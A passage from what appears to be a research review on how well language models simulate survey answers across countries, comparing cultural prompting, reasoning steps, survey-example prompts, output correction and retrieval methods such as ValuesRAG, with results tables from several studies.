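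The choice of countries may matter too. Wedgwood and colleagues found that even a short prediction prompt brought larger gains for Arab countries than for Britain or the United States, so Egypt has more room for improvement than Germany or the United Kingdom. Liu and colleagues report the template's results only as an average over all five countries, which could hide a gain for Mexico or China.

A less obvious difference is that AlKhamissi and colleagues left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American agreed. With those cases removed, a model that leans towards American answers can raise its score by changing its answers, but it can't lower it by changing a correct answer that both people shared. Liu and colleagues used no such filter.

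Suppose the Egyptian and the American agree in 40 of 100 cases. The plain prompt is right in 20 of those 40 and in 15 of the other 60, where they disagree. The new prompt is right in 14 of the 40 and 17 of the 60.

| Prompt | Right where they agree (of 40) | Right where they disagree (of 60) | Filtered accuracy | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 15 | 25% | 35% |
| New | 14 | 17 | 28% | 31% |

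These numbers are invented, but they show how one prompt could improve the filtered score, as in the Egyptian experiment, and still lower accuracy on the full set of answers, as in the second test. In the actual study, the removed cases were the easier ones. With the plain prompt in English, GPT-3.5's hard score was 30.17 percent over all cases and 23.42 percent after filtering. AlKhamissi and colleagues published unfiltered scores for the plain prompts but not for the template, though they could calculate the missing scores from the existing answers.

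That calculation would be the easiest way to find out whether there is a conflict. If the template also improved GPT-3.5's unfiltered score, differences in the models or the countries would become more likely explanations. For Mistral, unreadable answers remain the main suspected cause, and someone would have to examine the answers to check.

Luo and colleagues tested a prompting baseline, for which they cite AlKhamissi and colleagues, that may be a version of the template. If so, theirs is a third result. For personas with one attribute in 14 countries, the baseline raised Llama 3.1 8B's average distribution score from 81.25 to 81.64 out of 100. Liu and colleagues also found that the template improved Llama's distribution, but a gain of 0.39 points would hardly justify a paragraph of text for every answer.

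### Missing tests on current models

No published study appears to have tested the template on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Wedgwood and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with short country prompts, and *The American Ghost in the Machine* did the same with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The evidence for the survey task therefore comes mainly from tests of GPT-3.5 and three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

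The losses may not carry over to a frontier model. It should have little trouble writing a paragraph and then a readable number, so the failures that may explain Mistral's result should mostly disappear. It probably also has more information about Fayoum than a small model does, and the seven headings could prompt it to use that information. But the gains may shrink too, as they did on offensive Arabic when Zhang and colleagues moved to a larger model. A capable model may already take age, class and place into account when a prompt mentions them, without being told that they matter.

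## Other ways of reasoning before the answer

Other researchers ask for reasoning without the ethnographic template. Some ask a model to think before it answers, or switch on its built-in thinking mode. Others prescribe a sequence of steps from psychology, such as working out a person's values before guessing their opinion. These steps take more effort to write and run, so they should outperform both plain thinking and a direct answer to justify the extra effort.

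### Thinking on and off

In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning, which the tests of the template did not do. They described 100 WVS respondents to three models and asked 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. Each model answered once in each way. The Wasserstein distances below apparently count steps on the answer scale, so they aren't comparable with the normalised distances in earlier sections.

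| Model | Topic | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | Distance, direct | Distance, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Gender | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Politics | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 235B | Gender | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | Politics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 | Gender | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 | Politics | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

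Only Llama 4's answers on gender clearly improved on both scores. On religion, the distance fell slightly for GPT-4o-mini (0.70 to 0.68) but rose for Qwen3 (0.42 to 0.45) and Llama 4 (0.53 to 0.59). But the experiment included so few people and questions that it could easily have missed a gain of one or two points.

A much larger test did find a gain of about that size. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 5,000 respondents to the International Social Survey Programme from more than 30 countries. Switching on the thinking mode raised average accuracy by 0.51 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 0.89 for Qwen3-32B. Both models scored around 35 percent, compared with 22 percent for random guessing. Model size made a bigger difference. In the older Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 3.9 points. Training a model to reason at length hardly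 helped either. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.52 percent, while the original scored 38.41.

Measuring only accuracy may miss part of the benefit. In *Synthetic Personalities*, thinking hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the variance of Gemma 4's answers from 83 to 93 percent of the human variance. When the prompt contained the most information about each respondent, thinking also raised the correlation between simulated and real answers for every model. Qwen 3 reached the highest correlation, rising from 0.504 to 0.590. Correlation can rise without a gain in accuracy if a model's wrong answers move closer to the right ones. The results also suggest that reasoning helps more when the prompt includes details the model can reason about, which a line naming Egypt doesn't provide.

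The results for groups are less encouraging. *Survey Response Generation* found that reasoning sometimes worsened the match with subgroups, as with Qwen 3 8B on a German election survey. Asking the model to state the percentage of people who would choose each option worked well without open-ended reasoning. This is probably the first method to try for estimating a distribution, since it needs one short answer instead of many long ones.

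*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) compares Chile and the United States and reports that the most consistently effective prompt combined step-by-step reasoning, English and five examples. The alternative prompts changed the language, removed the examples or added background on the event. None removed only the reasoning, so its contribution remains unknown.

### From values to beliefs to norms

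Value–belief–norm reasoning gives the model steps to follow, whereas plain thinking leaves them open. The steps come from a 1999 theory of environmental behaviour, in which people's values shape their beliefs, their beliefs shape their sense of what they ought to do, and that sense shapes their behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) applied these steps to opinion surveys and added a way of choosing what goes into the persona.

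For the man from Fayoum, the model would first select the demographic details relevant to the question about revolution. It would then rank his answers to earlier questions by usefulness and keep the top eight. Next, it would infer his values from his circumstances and his beliefs and norms from his earlier answers, then predict his opinion. It would repeat the prediction with ten and twelve earlier answers and take the most common result.

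Do and colleagues tested this on American opinion polls, using 5,603 answers from 375 respondents. The starting prompt contained the respondent's demographics, ideology and eight earlier opinions. The table shows accuracy in percent, and "ChatGPT" refers to GPT-3.5.

| Prompt | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Instruct | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.22 | 51.95 | 44.16 |
| With plain step-by-step reasoning | 49.96 | 51.90 | 52.25 |
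| With value–belief–norm reasoning | 51.38 | 52.61 | 53.59 |
| Full method | 52.66 | 53.58 | 54.40 |

Reasoning through prescribed value–belief–norm steps raised Mistral's score by 9.4 points, but plain reasoning alone raised it by 8.1. Plain reasoning did not help the two OpenAI models. The prescribed steps scored higher than plain reasoning on all three models, but only by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The size of this advantage is uncertain because a single score in this test has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

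More reasoning could also reduce accuracy. When Do and colleagues had ChatGPT criticise and revise its own answers, accuracy fell to 43.14 percent, below the 46.60 percent it reached with no information about the respondent. Perhaps each round of revision gave the model another chance to replace the respondent's view with a more conventional one.

The full method raised GPT-4's score from 57.98 to 59.42 percent. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and all the respondents were American. They show that a prescribed order can help a little when the prompt already contains a person's opinions, but not that it helps a model distinguish between countries.

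*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used the same sequence in 62 countries. The study simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model received a participant's country, demographics, possessions, politics and view of the scientific consensus. In the value–belief–norm version, the models first inferred the person's environmental values, climate beliefs and norms, then predicted their answers.

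This improved the match with individual participants for some models and questions and worsened it for others. With GPT-4o-mini, the countries that gained more tended to be members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to have more internet access. Someone who adds reasoning to correct a Western default would want larger gains for countries outside the OECD and those with less internet access.

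The reasoning also made the simulated people too consistent. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with practical action, measured by how many trees they earned in a task. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, the correlation was 0.39 without the extra steps and 0.75 with them. Squaring these numbers gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which was about 1 percent for the humans and 56 percent for the model with value–belief–norm reasoning. People who believe in climate change but do little about it had largely disappeared. (Li and Ji found that the same steps usually improved estimates of how much a message changed people's answers, so the prompt may still be useful for that purpose.)

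### A personality in four stages

MARK is a more elaborate system, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Demographics*. They built it on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. They acknowledge the questionnaire's weak reliability and validity, but chose it because its theory ranks a person's mental functions in an order that a program can follow. In their worked example, the person is a 44-year-old married Catholic homemaker in urban Georgia, USA, and the question is how important family is in her life.

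| Stage | What the model does | Result for the homemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Stress analysis | Scores each fact about the person for stress from 0 to 100, keeps the important ones and summarises the rest | 70 for having spent savings and borrowed money, 40 for her employment status, 25 for her age |
| Personality prediction | Chooses a dominant mental function and a second one compatible with it; the theory supplies the other two | She relies first on past experience, then on harmony with other people |
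| Cognitive reasoning | Decides whether stress distorts each function, then reasons and answers once per function, with a weight | "Very important" (weights 0.6 and 0.5), "not very important" (0.3), "not at all important" (0.2) |
| Synthesis | Reviews the four answers for consistency and combines them | "Very important" |

Most people say that family is very important, so this case doesn't show whether predicting that answer takes four stages. The WVS tests are more informative. For the United States, Liu, Li and colleagues grouped similar respondents into 20 clusters and took 20 people from each. The first baseline prompt gave demographics and ideology, and the second added the respondent's three most relevant past opinions. The third came from WorldValuesBench, a test set based on the WVS, and gave only continent, type of residential area and education.

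The Jensen–Shannon similarity below compares two distributions, like the KL divergence, but treats them symmetrically. It equals 1 when they are identical.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-air | Demographics and ideology | 25.49% | 0.354 | 0.074 |
| GLM-4-air | With three opinions | 25.06% | 0.431 | 0.067 |
| GLM-4-air | WorldValuesBench | 26.98% | 0.381 | 0.045 |
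| GLM-4-air | MARK | 33.69% | 0.435 | 0.089 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Demographics and ideology | 30.75% | 0.456 | 0.069 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | With three opinions | 31.45% | 0.472 | 0.070 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | WorldValuesBench | 24.23% | 0.358 | 0.036 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | MARK | 46.98% | 0.520 | 0.056 |

MARK had the best accuracy on both models, beating the next-best prompt by 6.7 points on GLM-4-air and 15.5 on Doubao. (*Beyond Demographics* states in its text that MARK gained 4.3 points over the three-opinion prompt on GLM-4-air, but the table implies 8.6.) But MARK also had the worst Wasserstein distance of the four prompts on GLM-4-air. In a smaller test with 20 Chinese respondents, its accuracy on Doubao was 44 to 45 percent, while no baseline exceeded 33 percent. On GLM-4-air, its accuracy was about 31 percent, below the three-opinion prompt's 35 percent or so.

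A prompt that asked only how someone from the United States would respond also did surprisingly well. When Liu, Li and colleagues compared its answers with those of the whole American sample, its Wasserstein distance was 0.049 on GLM-4-air and 0.022 on Doubao. MARK's distances were larger, at 0.103 and 0.114. MARK did better on Jensen–Shannon similarity, but the two scores are hard to reconcile. With GPT-4o, the country-only prompt had a similarity of 0.46 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.021. A similarity of 0.46 means that more than a quarter of the answers would have to change to match the sample, which should give a normalised distance of at least 0.03 on scales of up to ten options. The published distances must therefore use a different calculation, so the accuracy figures are a safer guide.

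The ablation doesn't show where MARK's gain comes from, because it kept only one of the four mental functions in each test instead of removing the stages one at a time. On GLM-4-air, accuracy fell from 33.69 percent to between 15.74 and 16.25 percent, depending on which function remained, far below the 25.49 percent for the prompt with demographics and ideology. The dominant function usually has the largest weight in the final answer, so it should do nearly as well alone as with the others. Perhaps the shortened system often failed to give a usable answer, or perhaps the synthesis stage normally works out a new answer instead of combining the four functions' answers.

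In a more direct test of the theory, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the predicted personalities with random ones, and Doubao's accuracy stayed at about 47 percent. If a random personality works as well as a predicted one, inferring the right one can't be what makes MARK accurate, though they present the result as evidence of robustness. The gain may come from MARK's profile, which draws on 30 facts about the respondent, or from reviewing four answers before choosing one. A fairer baseline would give the model the same profile and have it answer four times with ordinary reasoning before a final review.

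### Recall, stereotype or default

Reasoning before the answer could bring the model's answers closer to the survey results by drawing on facts that a direct answer would leave unused, such as what the upheaval of 2011 meant to people in Fayoum. But writing about a group can also lead the model to a stereotype, or let it reason its way back to its default view.

Yu and colleagues describe cases that look like both kinds of failure. A man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model mentioned in its reasoning that society used to favour boys, but dismissed this, gave the man egalitarian views and chose "strongly disagree". A less educated Protestant woman agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work. The model wrote of her deep fulfilment in managing her home and chose "strongly agree", which is closer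 to a stereotype.

Yu and colleagues also had models generate claims about each of a respondent's attributes before answering, to draw out more varied views. On half the questions, the models generated claims on the same side regardless of the attributes. For example, the claims always supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places. The final answers became more varied, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on gender fell from 0.40 to 0.30. If a model produces only one view of a question, reasoning about that view won't reveal how groups differ.

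The written reasoning also may not show what determined the answer. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked GPT-4o which values it would encourage in 4,941 situations where someone wanted advice, then compared these with the values in the advice it gave. The distance between them increased slightly when the model reasoned first, from 0.1685 to 0.1785. The model often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of the advice. On a related score, reasoning worsened the match for three of four models but improved it for Gemini 3 Flash.

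That experiment tests whether a model acts on its own stated values, whereas cultural prompting is meant to make it reproduce someone else's. GPT-4o could match its own values perfectly and still be wrong about Egyptians, so the result is no evidence that reasoning first worsens the match with survey data. It is still a reason to judge the reasoning by the final answers rather than by how sensible it sounds.

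Those answers can help separate the explanations. Let $h_g$ be the average human answer in group $g$ and $m_g$ the model's, with $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ their averages over all groups. The slope

$$b = \frac{\sum_g (h_g-\bar h)(m_g-\bar m)}{\sum_g (h_g-\bar h)^2}$$

shows how strongly the model's answers follow the real differences between groups. Suppose three groups of Egyptians average 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 on a question. A model that gives 2.0 for all of them has a slope of 0, and one that gives 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 has a slope of 2. If reasoning moves the slope from 0 towards 1, the model is making better use of what it knows about the groups. A slope well above 1 indicates stereotyping. If the slope falls towards 0 and the answers approach those the model gives without a country or persona, reasoning has returned it to its default.

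A second test would swap the paragraphs, so that the model answers for the man from Fayoum after reading reasoning about someone from another country. If the swapped paragraph helped just as much, the benefit couldn't come from facts about Egypt. MARK's random personalities are the closest to such a test so far, and the results suggest that recall isn't the source of the benefit. The increase in correlation that Li and Ji found is the clearest sign of stereotyping, although it comes from small models and climate questions. There is still no direct evidence that reasoning helps a model recall useful facts about a country's values. Supplying the relevant norms in the prompt, as some retrieval systems do, would show whether a model can use such facts when it doesn't have to recall them.

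## Putting survey results into the prompt

If a model can't recall what people in a country think, the prompt can supply this information, most easily as other results from the same survey. Researchers have written these results into prompts as completed statements, percentages and a country's scores on cultural dimensions. They have also used a few survey results to correct a model's answers afterwards.

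### Five statements from one country

Choenni and Shutova's self-alignment method, published in 2024, uses completed statements. They took 237 sentence templates that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had made in 2023 from the WVS. In "Religion is _ to me", for example, the model picks "important" or "unimportant". The templates cover 11 of the survey's 13 topics, because the questions on economic values and political priorities couldn't be turned into such sentences.

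To fill in the answer for an example, Choenni and Shutova totalled the survey responses in each half of the answer scale and chose the half with more. On a ten-point scale, they counted 1 to 5 as "disagree" and 6 to 10 as "agree". An example therefore reads the same whether 51 or 95 percent of the country holds the view.

Choenni and Shutova compared four ways of choosing the five examples for each test statement: at random from the whole survey, at random from the same topic, by similar wording within the topic, and by similar wording across all topics. They measured similarity with chrF++, which counts the words and letter sequences that two sentences share. For example, the test statement "Family is important" would be paired with "Friends are important".

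The model first answered each statement ten times without examples. If any answer differed from the national majority's, the model answered that statement ten more times with examples. For Llama 3 8B, prompted in English and compared with the United States, 117 statements qualified. Choosing examples by wording across all topics worked best, raising the share of majority answers on 73 percent of these statements. Shuffling the five examples didn't change that figure.

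| Model (English, United States) | Statements tested | Closer to the majority | Unchanged | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 117 | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 103 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 103 | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| Command R 35B | 97 | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| BLOOMz 7B | 197 | 51% | 13% | 31% |

(The published figures for BLOOMz add up to only 95 percent.) All five models are now several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The method and this way of testing it are both still in use, and the test makes the examples look better than they are.

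A statement enters the test only if the model's first ten answers to it include a mistake. If the model gives the majority answer to such a statement 90 percent of the time and examples have no effect, ten new answers would still beat the first ten in 53 percent of cases and do worse in only 18 percent, by luck alone. The test also leaves out the 120 statements that Llama got right every time, where examples could only have lowered its score. Command R's result is more convincing than Llama's, although its percentage is lower. Command R was wrong nearly every time on most of its test statements, so luck can't explain much of its improvement.

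Choenni and Shutova repeated the test in 13 other languages, each paired with one country, and the results varied widely. In Romanian, examples improved 76 percent of the statements for Llama but only 59 percent for Mistral, which got worse on 33 percent. For BLOOMz, the share improved ranged from 49 percent in Urdu (for Pakistan) to 69 percent in Greek, and was higher in most other languages than in English. These differences can't be attributed to culture, because the prompt language, the examples and the target country all changed together. Gains were fairly even across most topics but varied more on politics.

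### Random examples and wrong countries

Random examples did worse than examples with similar wording, even though both came from the same country. Answers to related questions were therefore more useful to the model than a general impression of American values.

Choenni and Shutova didn't run the more important control, which would keep the same questions but use another country's answers, such as five Iranian answers in a test against the United States. If those had helped as much, the examples would have worked by showing the model how to respond to a survey rather than by telling it about Americans. This test needs questions on which the two countries' majorities differ, because otherwise the two prompts are identical.

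The study also does not compare this method with a prompt that names the country. An American reader might guess that the five statements come from the United States, and a model may do the same. If so, a single line naming the country could have had much the same effect.

### Copying an answer or inferring an attitude

Choosing survey examples worded like the target question helps partly because it retrieves questions with nearly the same answer. A model can then answer correctly without understanding how values fit together.

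One of Choenni and Shutova's test statements was "I _ that immigration increases the risk of terrorism", and the American majority disagrees. The table shows three possible prompts, each with three American answers taken from their published examples.

| Three answers in the prompt | Copying the commonest answer | Inferring an attitude |
|---|---|---|
| I disagree that immigration increases the crime rate. I disagree that it leads to social conflict. I agree that it strengthens cultural diversity. | Disagree | Disagree |
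| I agree that immigration increases employment. I agree that it strengthens cultural diversity. I agree that it fills important job vacancies. | Agree | Disagree |
| I agree that there is a God. I disagree that men make better political leaders than women. I have complete confidence in the courts. | No clear answer | Uncertain |

With the first prompt, the model can replace "the crime rate" with "the risk of terrorism" and keep the answer. With the second, copying gives the wrong answer, because the model has to distinguish the three statements, which are all favourable to immigration, from the test statement, which isn't. Prompts like the second are therefore better for testing whether a model infers attitudes. The third prompt requires knowledge of how religion, gender equality and trust relate to views on immigration in the United States, and even a political scientist might be unsure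 of the answer.

Choenni and Shutova prompted Llama to explain some of its improved answers. On immigration, its explanation correctly cited the earlier statements' positive view of immigrants. In a few other cases, the only reason given was that it should agree because the previous statements had agreed. It also correctly answered that the speaker had no confidence in the government, but its explanation wrongly treated the press and parliament as part of the executive branch. The model wrote these explanations after answering, so they are weak evidence of how it chose. A better check is to measure how often copying the answer from the most similar example would be right.

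### Percentages instead of majorities

Choenni and Shutova's score rewards a model for giving the majority answer every time. Examples can show how a country's answers are distributed, rather than only which answer is most common. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models for the percentage of people who would choose each option. They used 144 WVS questions, eight models and ten countries.

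Every prompt contained five examples. In the first two conditions, the examples only showed the answer format. One of these conditions named no country, and the other told the model to pretend to be a member of the target country. The third condition kept that instruction but used the country's real percentages on five questions as the examples. The score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, so higher is better.

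| Country and prompt language | Eight models: no country | Country named | Country and real percentages | GPT-5: no country | Country named | Country and real percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, English | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.860 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| China, Chinese | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.904 |
| Germany, English | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.898 |
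| Germany, German | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.922 |

With English prompts, the examples improved the match with China for seven of the eight models, but the match with Germany for only three. With prompts in the local language, they improved the match with both countries for all eight models. The average gain for China in English was 0.024, about as much as naming the country had added. Leaked answers alone can't explain this gain, because even if the five example questions had also been in the test and every model had copied their answers perfectly, the score would have risen by less than 0.006.

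GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, benefited much less. Naming China in English raised its score by 0.061, and the real percentages added only 0.004. For Germany, the percentages lowered the score by 0.015 in English and raised it by 0.009 in German. Perhaps GPT-5 had already learned roughly what the five examples could provide, or perhaps five questions give too little information about the other 139.

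This comparison is better than the one for self-alignment because it gives every condition the same number of examples and includes a prompt that names the country. It still doesn't include real percentages from a country other than China, which would show whether the models learned something about China or just how divided people usually are on survey questions.

### A country's scores in the system prompt

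A prompt can also contain a summary of the whole country instead of answers to single questions. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach, called aggregate prompting, with data from GLOBE. GLOBE surveyed about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and future orientation.

The one-line prompt gave the user's country, such as Brazil, and said the model could use this information. The aggregate prompt added Brazil's scores on nine dimensions, with a definition of each. Both went into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. The model then gave advice on 900 everyday dilemmas, 100 per dimension. One was whether to apply for a senior job in competition with several coworkers. Another language model, GPT-5 Mini, scored each reply from 1 to 7. The error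 was the gap between the model's mean score and the country's score on each dimension, averaged over all nine.

The aggregate prompt therefore contains the same numbers that the test compares the model's answers with, so a good score would have been poor evidence that the model understood Brazil. Even so, with Llama 3.1 8B and five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), this prompt often did no better than one that named no country. The one-line prompt reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

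The scores are probably hard for the model to turn into decisions. If a reply in favour of applying for the job scores 6 and one against it scores 2, the model has to give the first kind of reply in 62.5 percent of the dilemmas to match a country's score of 4.5. It sees one dilemma at a time, so it can't tell from the 4.5 which reply to give. The five countries also differ by only 0.49 points per dimension on average, which gives the model little basis for choosing between two courses of action. An example such as "most people here would avoid competing with a colleague" would be much easier to use.

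Training worked better than prompting. Agarwal and colleagues used survey answers from 100 people per country to generate dilemmas, each with one reply that the respondent would prefer and one that they would not. They then trained a separate version of Llama for each country on roughly 18,000 of these dilemmas. The reduction in error ranged from 15.7 percent for Japan to 27.7 percent for India. The survey answers came from the IVS, so this method, unlike the aggregate prompt, did not use the GLOBE scores.

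However, most of that gain seems to have little to do with the particular country. Training seems mainly to have corrected a tendency that was wrong for all five countries. For India, the error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. But the five trained models differed from one another by only 0.089 points on average, 18 percent as much as the countries really differ. Using another country's model for India could therefore add only about 0.09 to the error, and would keep roughly three quarters of the gain.

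Evaluators in India and Japan who compared pairs of replies picked the trained model's reply as more typical of their country with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.71. In Brazil the probability was 0.58, which could be chance. The dilemmas were ones on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would be less visible in ordinary use.

The comparison also doesn't show that prompting in general is much weaker than training. Telling a model where its user lives is a mild instruction, and it helped less than asking for a prediction in Wedgwood and colleagues' study. The prompts also ran on small models. On two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training reduced the error for Brazil by only 6 to 7 percent.

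### Correcting the answers afterwards

A few survey results can also help without going into the prompt. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used them to correct the percentages that models gave. They compared each model's share for an answer option, $m_k$, with the real share and fitted a function $f$ that turns one into the other. On new questions, the corrected share is

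$$\tilde m_k = \frac{f(m_k)}{\sum_j f(m_j)}.$$

If a model tends to put 60 percent on an option that only 25 percent of people choose, $f$ learns to reduce such large shares. The division makes the corrected shares add up to 100 percent.

Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on questions from the WVS, the Wellcome Global Monitor (a worldwide survey about science and health) and OpinionQA, a set of American poll questions. They compared the models' answers with those of demographic groups, such as people with low incomes. The correction improved the match in 94.8 percent of combinations of survey, model and method, by 16.3 points out of 100 on average. One to ten examples were usually enough, each giving one group's full set of percentages for one question.

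They also put the same five examples into the prompt, which allows a direct comparison. These are averages for five models that stated percentages.

| Survey | Group named in the prompt | No examples | Five examples in the prompt | Corrected with the same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | No | 74.6 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| WVS | Yes | 75.9 | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| Wellcome | No | 82.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| Wellcome | Yes | 84.0 | 79.1 | 87.4 |
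| OpinionQA | No | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| OpinionQA | Yes | 83.4 | 80.1 | 88.3 |

The five examples were a random sample from all groups and questions in the training data, so most described groups other than the target. They still helped on all three surveys when the prompt named no group. This is the closest thing to a test with examples from the wrong country, and it suggests that much of the benefit of percentage examples comes from showing how spread out human answers are. When the prompt named a group, the examples made the match worse on two of the surveys, perhaps because they contradicted the description.

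The correction has a similar weakness. With the full training data and no group in the prompt, nine of the 15 corrected WVS scores were exactly 80.3, across four models and all three ways of asking. This is probably because $f$ had become flat, which means it returns the same number for every option. A four-point question then gets 25 percent on each option, whatever the model's own answer was. Such an answer contains no information about anybody's values, but it scored better than the models' own answers, which put too much probability on one option. A correction fitted on the other two surveys also improved the WVS match in 90.6 percent of cases, as expected if it mostly reduces overconfidence.

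On the Wellcome survey, the average score for Western Africa rose from 80.6 to 89.4, while the average for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. Jordan and Finland showed the same pattern when a prompt named the country.

### Which examples to use

Five examples are a sensible start, mainly because most of the studies used five and there is hardly any evidence on other numbers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that cutting the format examples from five to three barely changed the ranking of countries, but those examples contained no national data. Each example is only a line or two, so testing three, five and ten on held-out questions takes little compute.

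The examples should follow a line that names the country. They should give percentages if the aim is to reproduce the spread of opinion, but majority statements are enough for a typical answer. If individuals' survey answers are available, a value persona is also worth trying, since it outperformed examples in Abels and colleagues' test.

The choice of topics depends on the new question. If the survey already contains very similar questions, their results will probably give the best answer, and a model may add little. For a new topic, two or three related questions and a few from other areas seem a reasonable mixture, although nobody appears to have tested it. For the question about revolution, a prompt for Egypt could include confidence in the government and willingness to join a demonstration, along with religion, economic equality and the importance of democracy. Trust in institutions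 is worth including because models given only a country name do badly on it.

The examples should also include at least one question that divides the country, and a mix of agreement and disagreement so that the model can't do well by repeating the previous answer. Before relying on the examples, a user should run the same prompt with another country's percentages. If the model's answers match Egypt's just as well when the percentages come from Sweden, the model has learned nothing about Egypt from the examples.

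## Retrieving cultural context for each question

With a fixed set, the prompt includes the same five survey results for every question about Egypt, whether the respondent is a student in Cairo or the man from Fayoum. Retrieval instead selects the added text for each respondent or question. This text may be more relevant than anything in a fixed list, but it may also be misleading.

### Three neighbours for the man from Fayoum

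Before ValuesRAG, a system by Seo and colleagues, can search for similar people, a language model has to summarize every respondent to the World Values Survey (WVS). (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding search results to a prompt.) The model writes 13 short summaries of each respondent's values, one per survey topic, and merges them into a single paragraph. It also writes a paragraph on the person's circumstances, such as country, age, sex, education, class and employment. That makes 15 texts for each of 97,221 respondents, or about 1.46 million in total, though they only have to be written once.

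To answer for the man from Fayoum, the system turns his description into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. If $a$ is his embedding and $b$ is that of a WVS respondent's description, their similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The model that re-ranks the 100 closest candidates reads each one's summary alongside the man's description and scores the match.

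The final prompt contains his description, the three best summaries and the question. It tells the model to compare the three people's circumstances with his, decide who resembles him most, infer his answer from their values, and return an option number.

The search doesn't use the question, so the man gets the same three neighbours whether the question is about revolution or God. Each neighbour's paragraph has to cover 207 survey answers, so it may not mention the topic. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the question is whether premarital sex is wrong, and the respondent is a married American Protestant aged 63. The two value summaries they print mention family, tolerance, civil rights and political moderation, but not sex or marriage. A search can also start from the question. *ValueSim* (2025), which models individuals through generated backstories, includes a baseline that adds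 to the prompt the segments of the person's own profile that are relevant to the question.

### Five prompts on six surveys

Seo and colleagues tested ValuesRAG on six surveys other than the WVS, so the test respondents weren't in the store. These were the European Values Study (211 value questions), the General Social Survey for the United States (44), its Chinese counterpart (58), a Pew Research Center survey of India (33), the AmericasBarometer for Latin America (48) and the Afrobarometer for 34 African countries (144). The score is the share of individual answers that fall in the correct half of the scale, so "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer.

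The comparison includes four simpler prompts. The first, a plain prompt, contains no information about the respondent. Seo and colleagues call the second "role assignment" and credit it to Tao and colleagues, but it gives a full demographic summary instead of just a country. The third contains five examples drawn at random from the test survey, and the fourth combines the demographics with such examples. All scores are percentages.

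| Model and survey | Plain | Five examples | Demographics | Demographics and examples | ValuesRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Europe | 55.66 | 52.71 | 57.38 | 59.38 | 60.21 |
| GPT-4o mini, United States | 60.26 | 65.38 | 75.64 | 72.92 | 77.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, China | 40.19 | 46.31 | 48.13 | 50.48 | 53.87 |
| GPT-4o mini, India | 61.09 | 58.04 | 61.64 | 63.30 | 70.01 |
| GPT-4o mini, Latin America | 41.95 | 42.20 | 47.42 | 44.14 | 50.30 |
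| GPT-4o mini, Africa | 39.23 | 42.58 | 55.63 | 53.05 | 59.53 |
| **GPT-4o mini, average** | 49.73 | 51.20 | 57.64 | 57.21 | 61.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Europe | 54.19 | 52.25 | 55.98 | 58.45 | 58.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, United States | 64.08 | 63.76 | 74.93 | 71.93 | 76.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, China | 45.02 | 45.59 | 47.70 | 50.26 | 53.37 |
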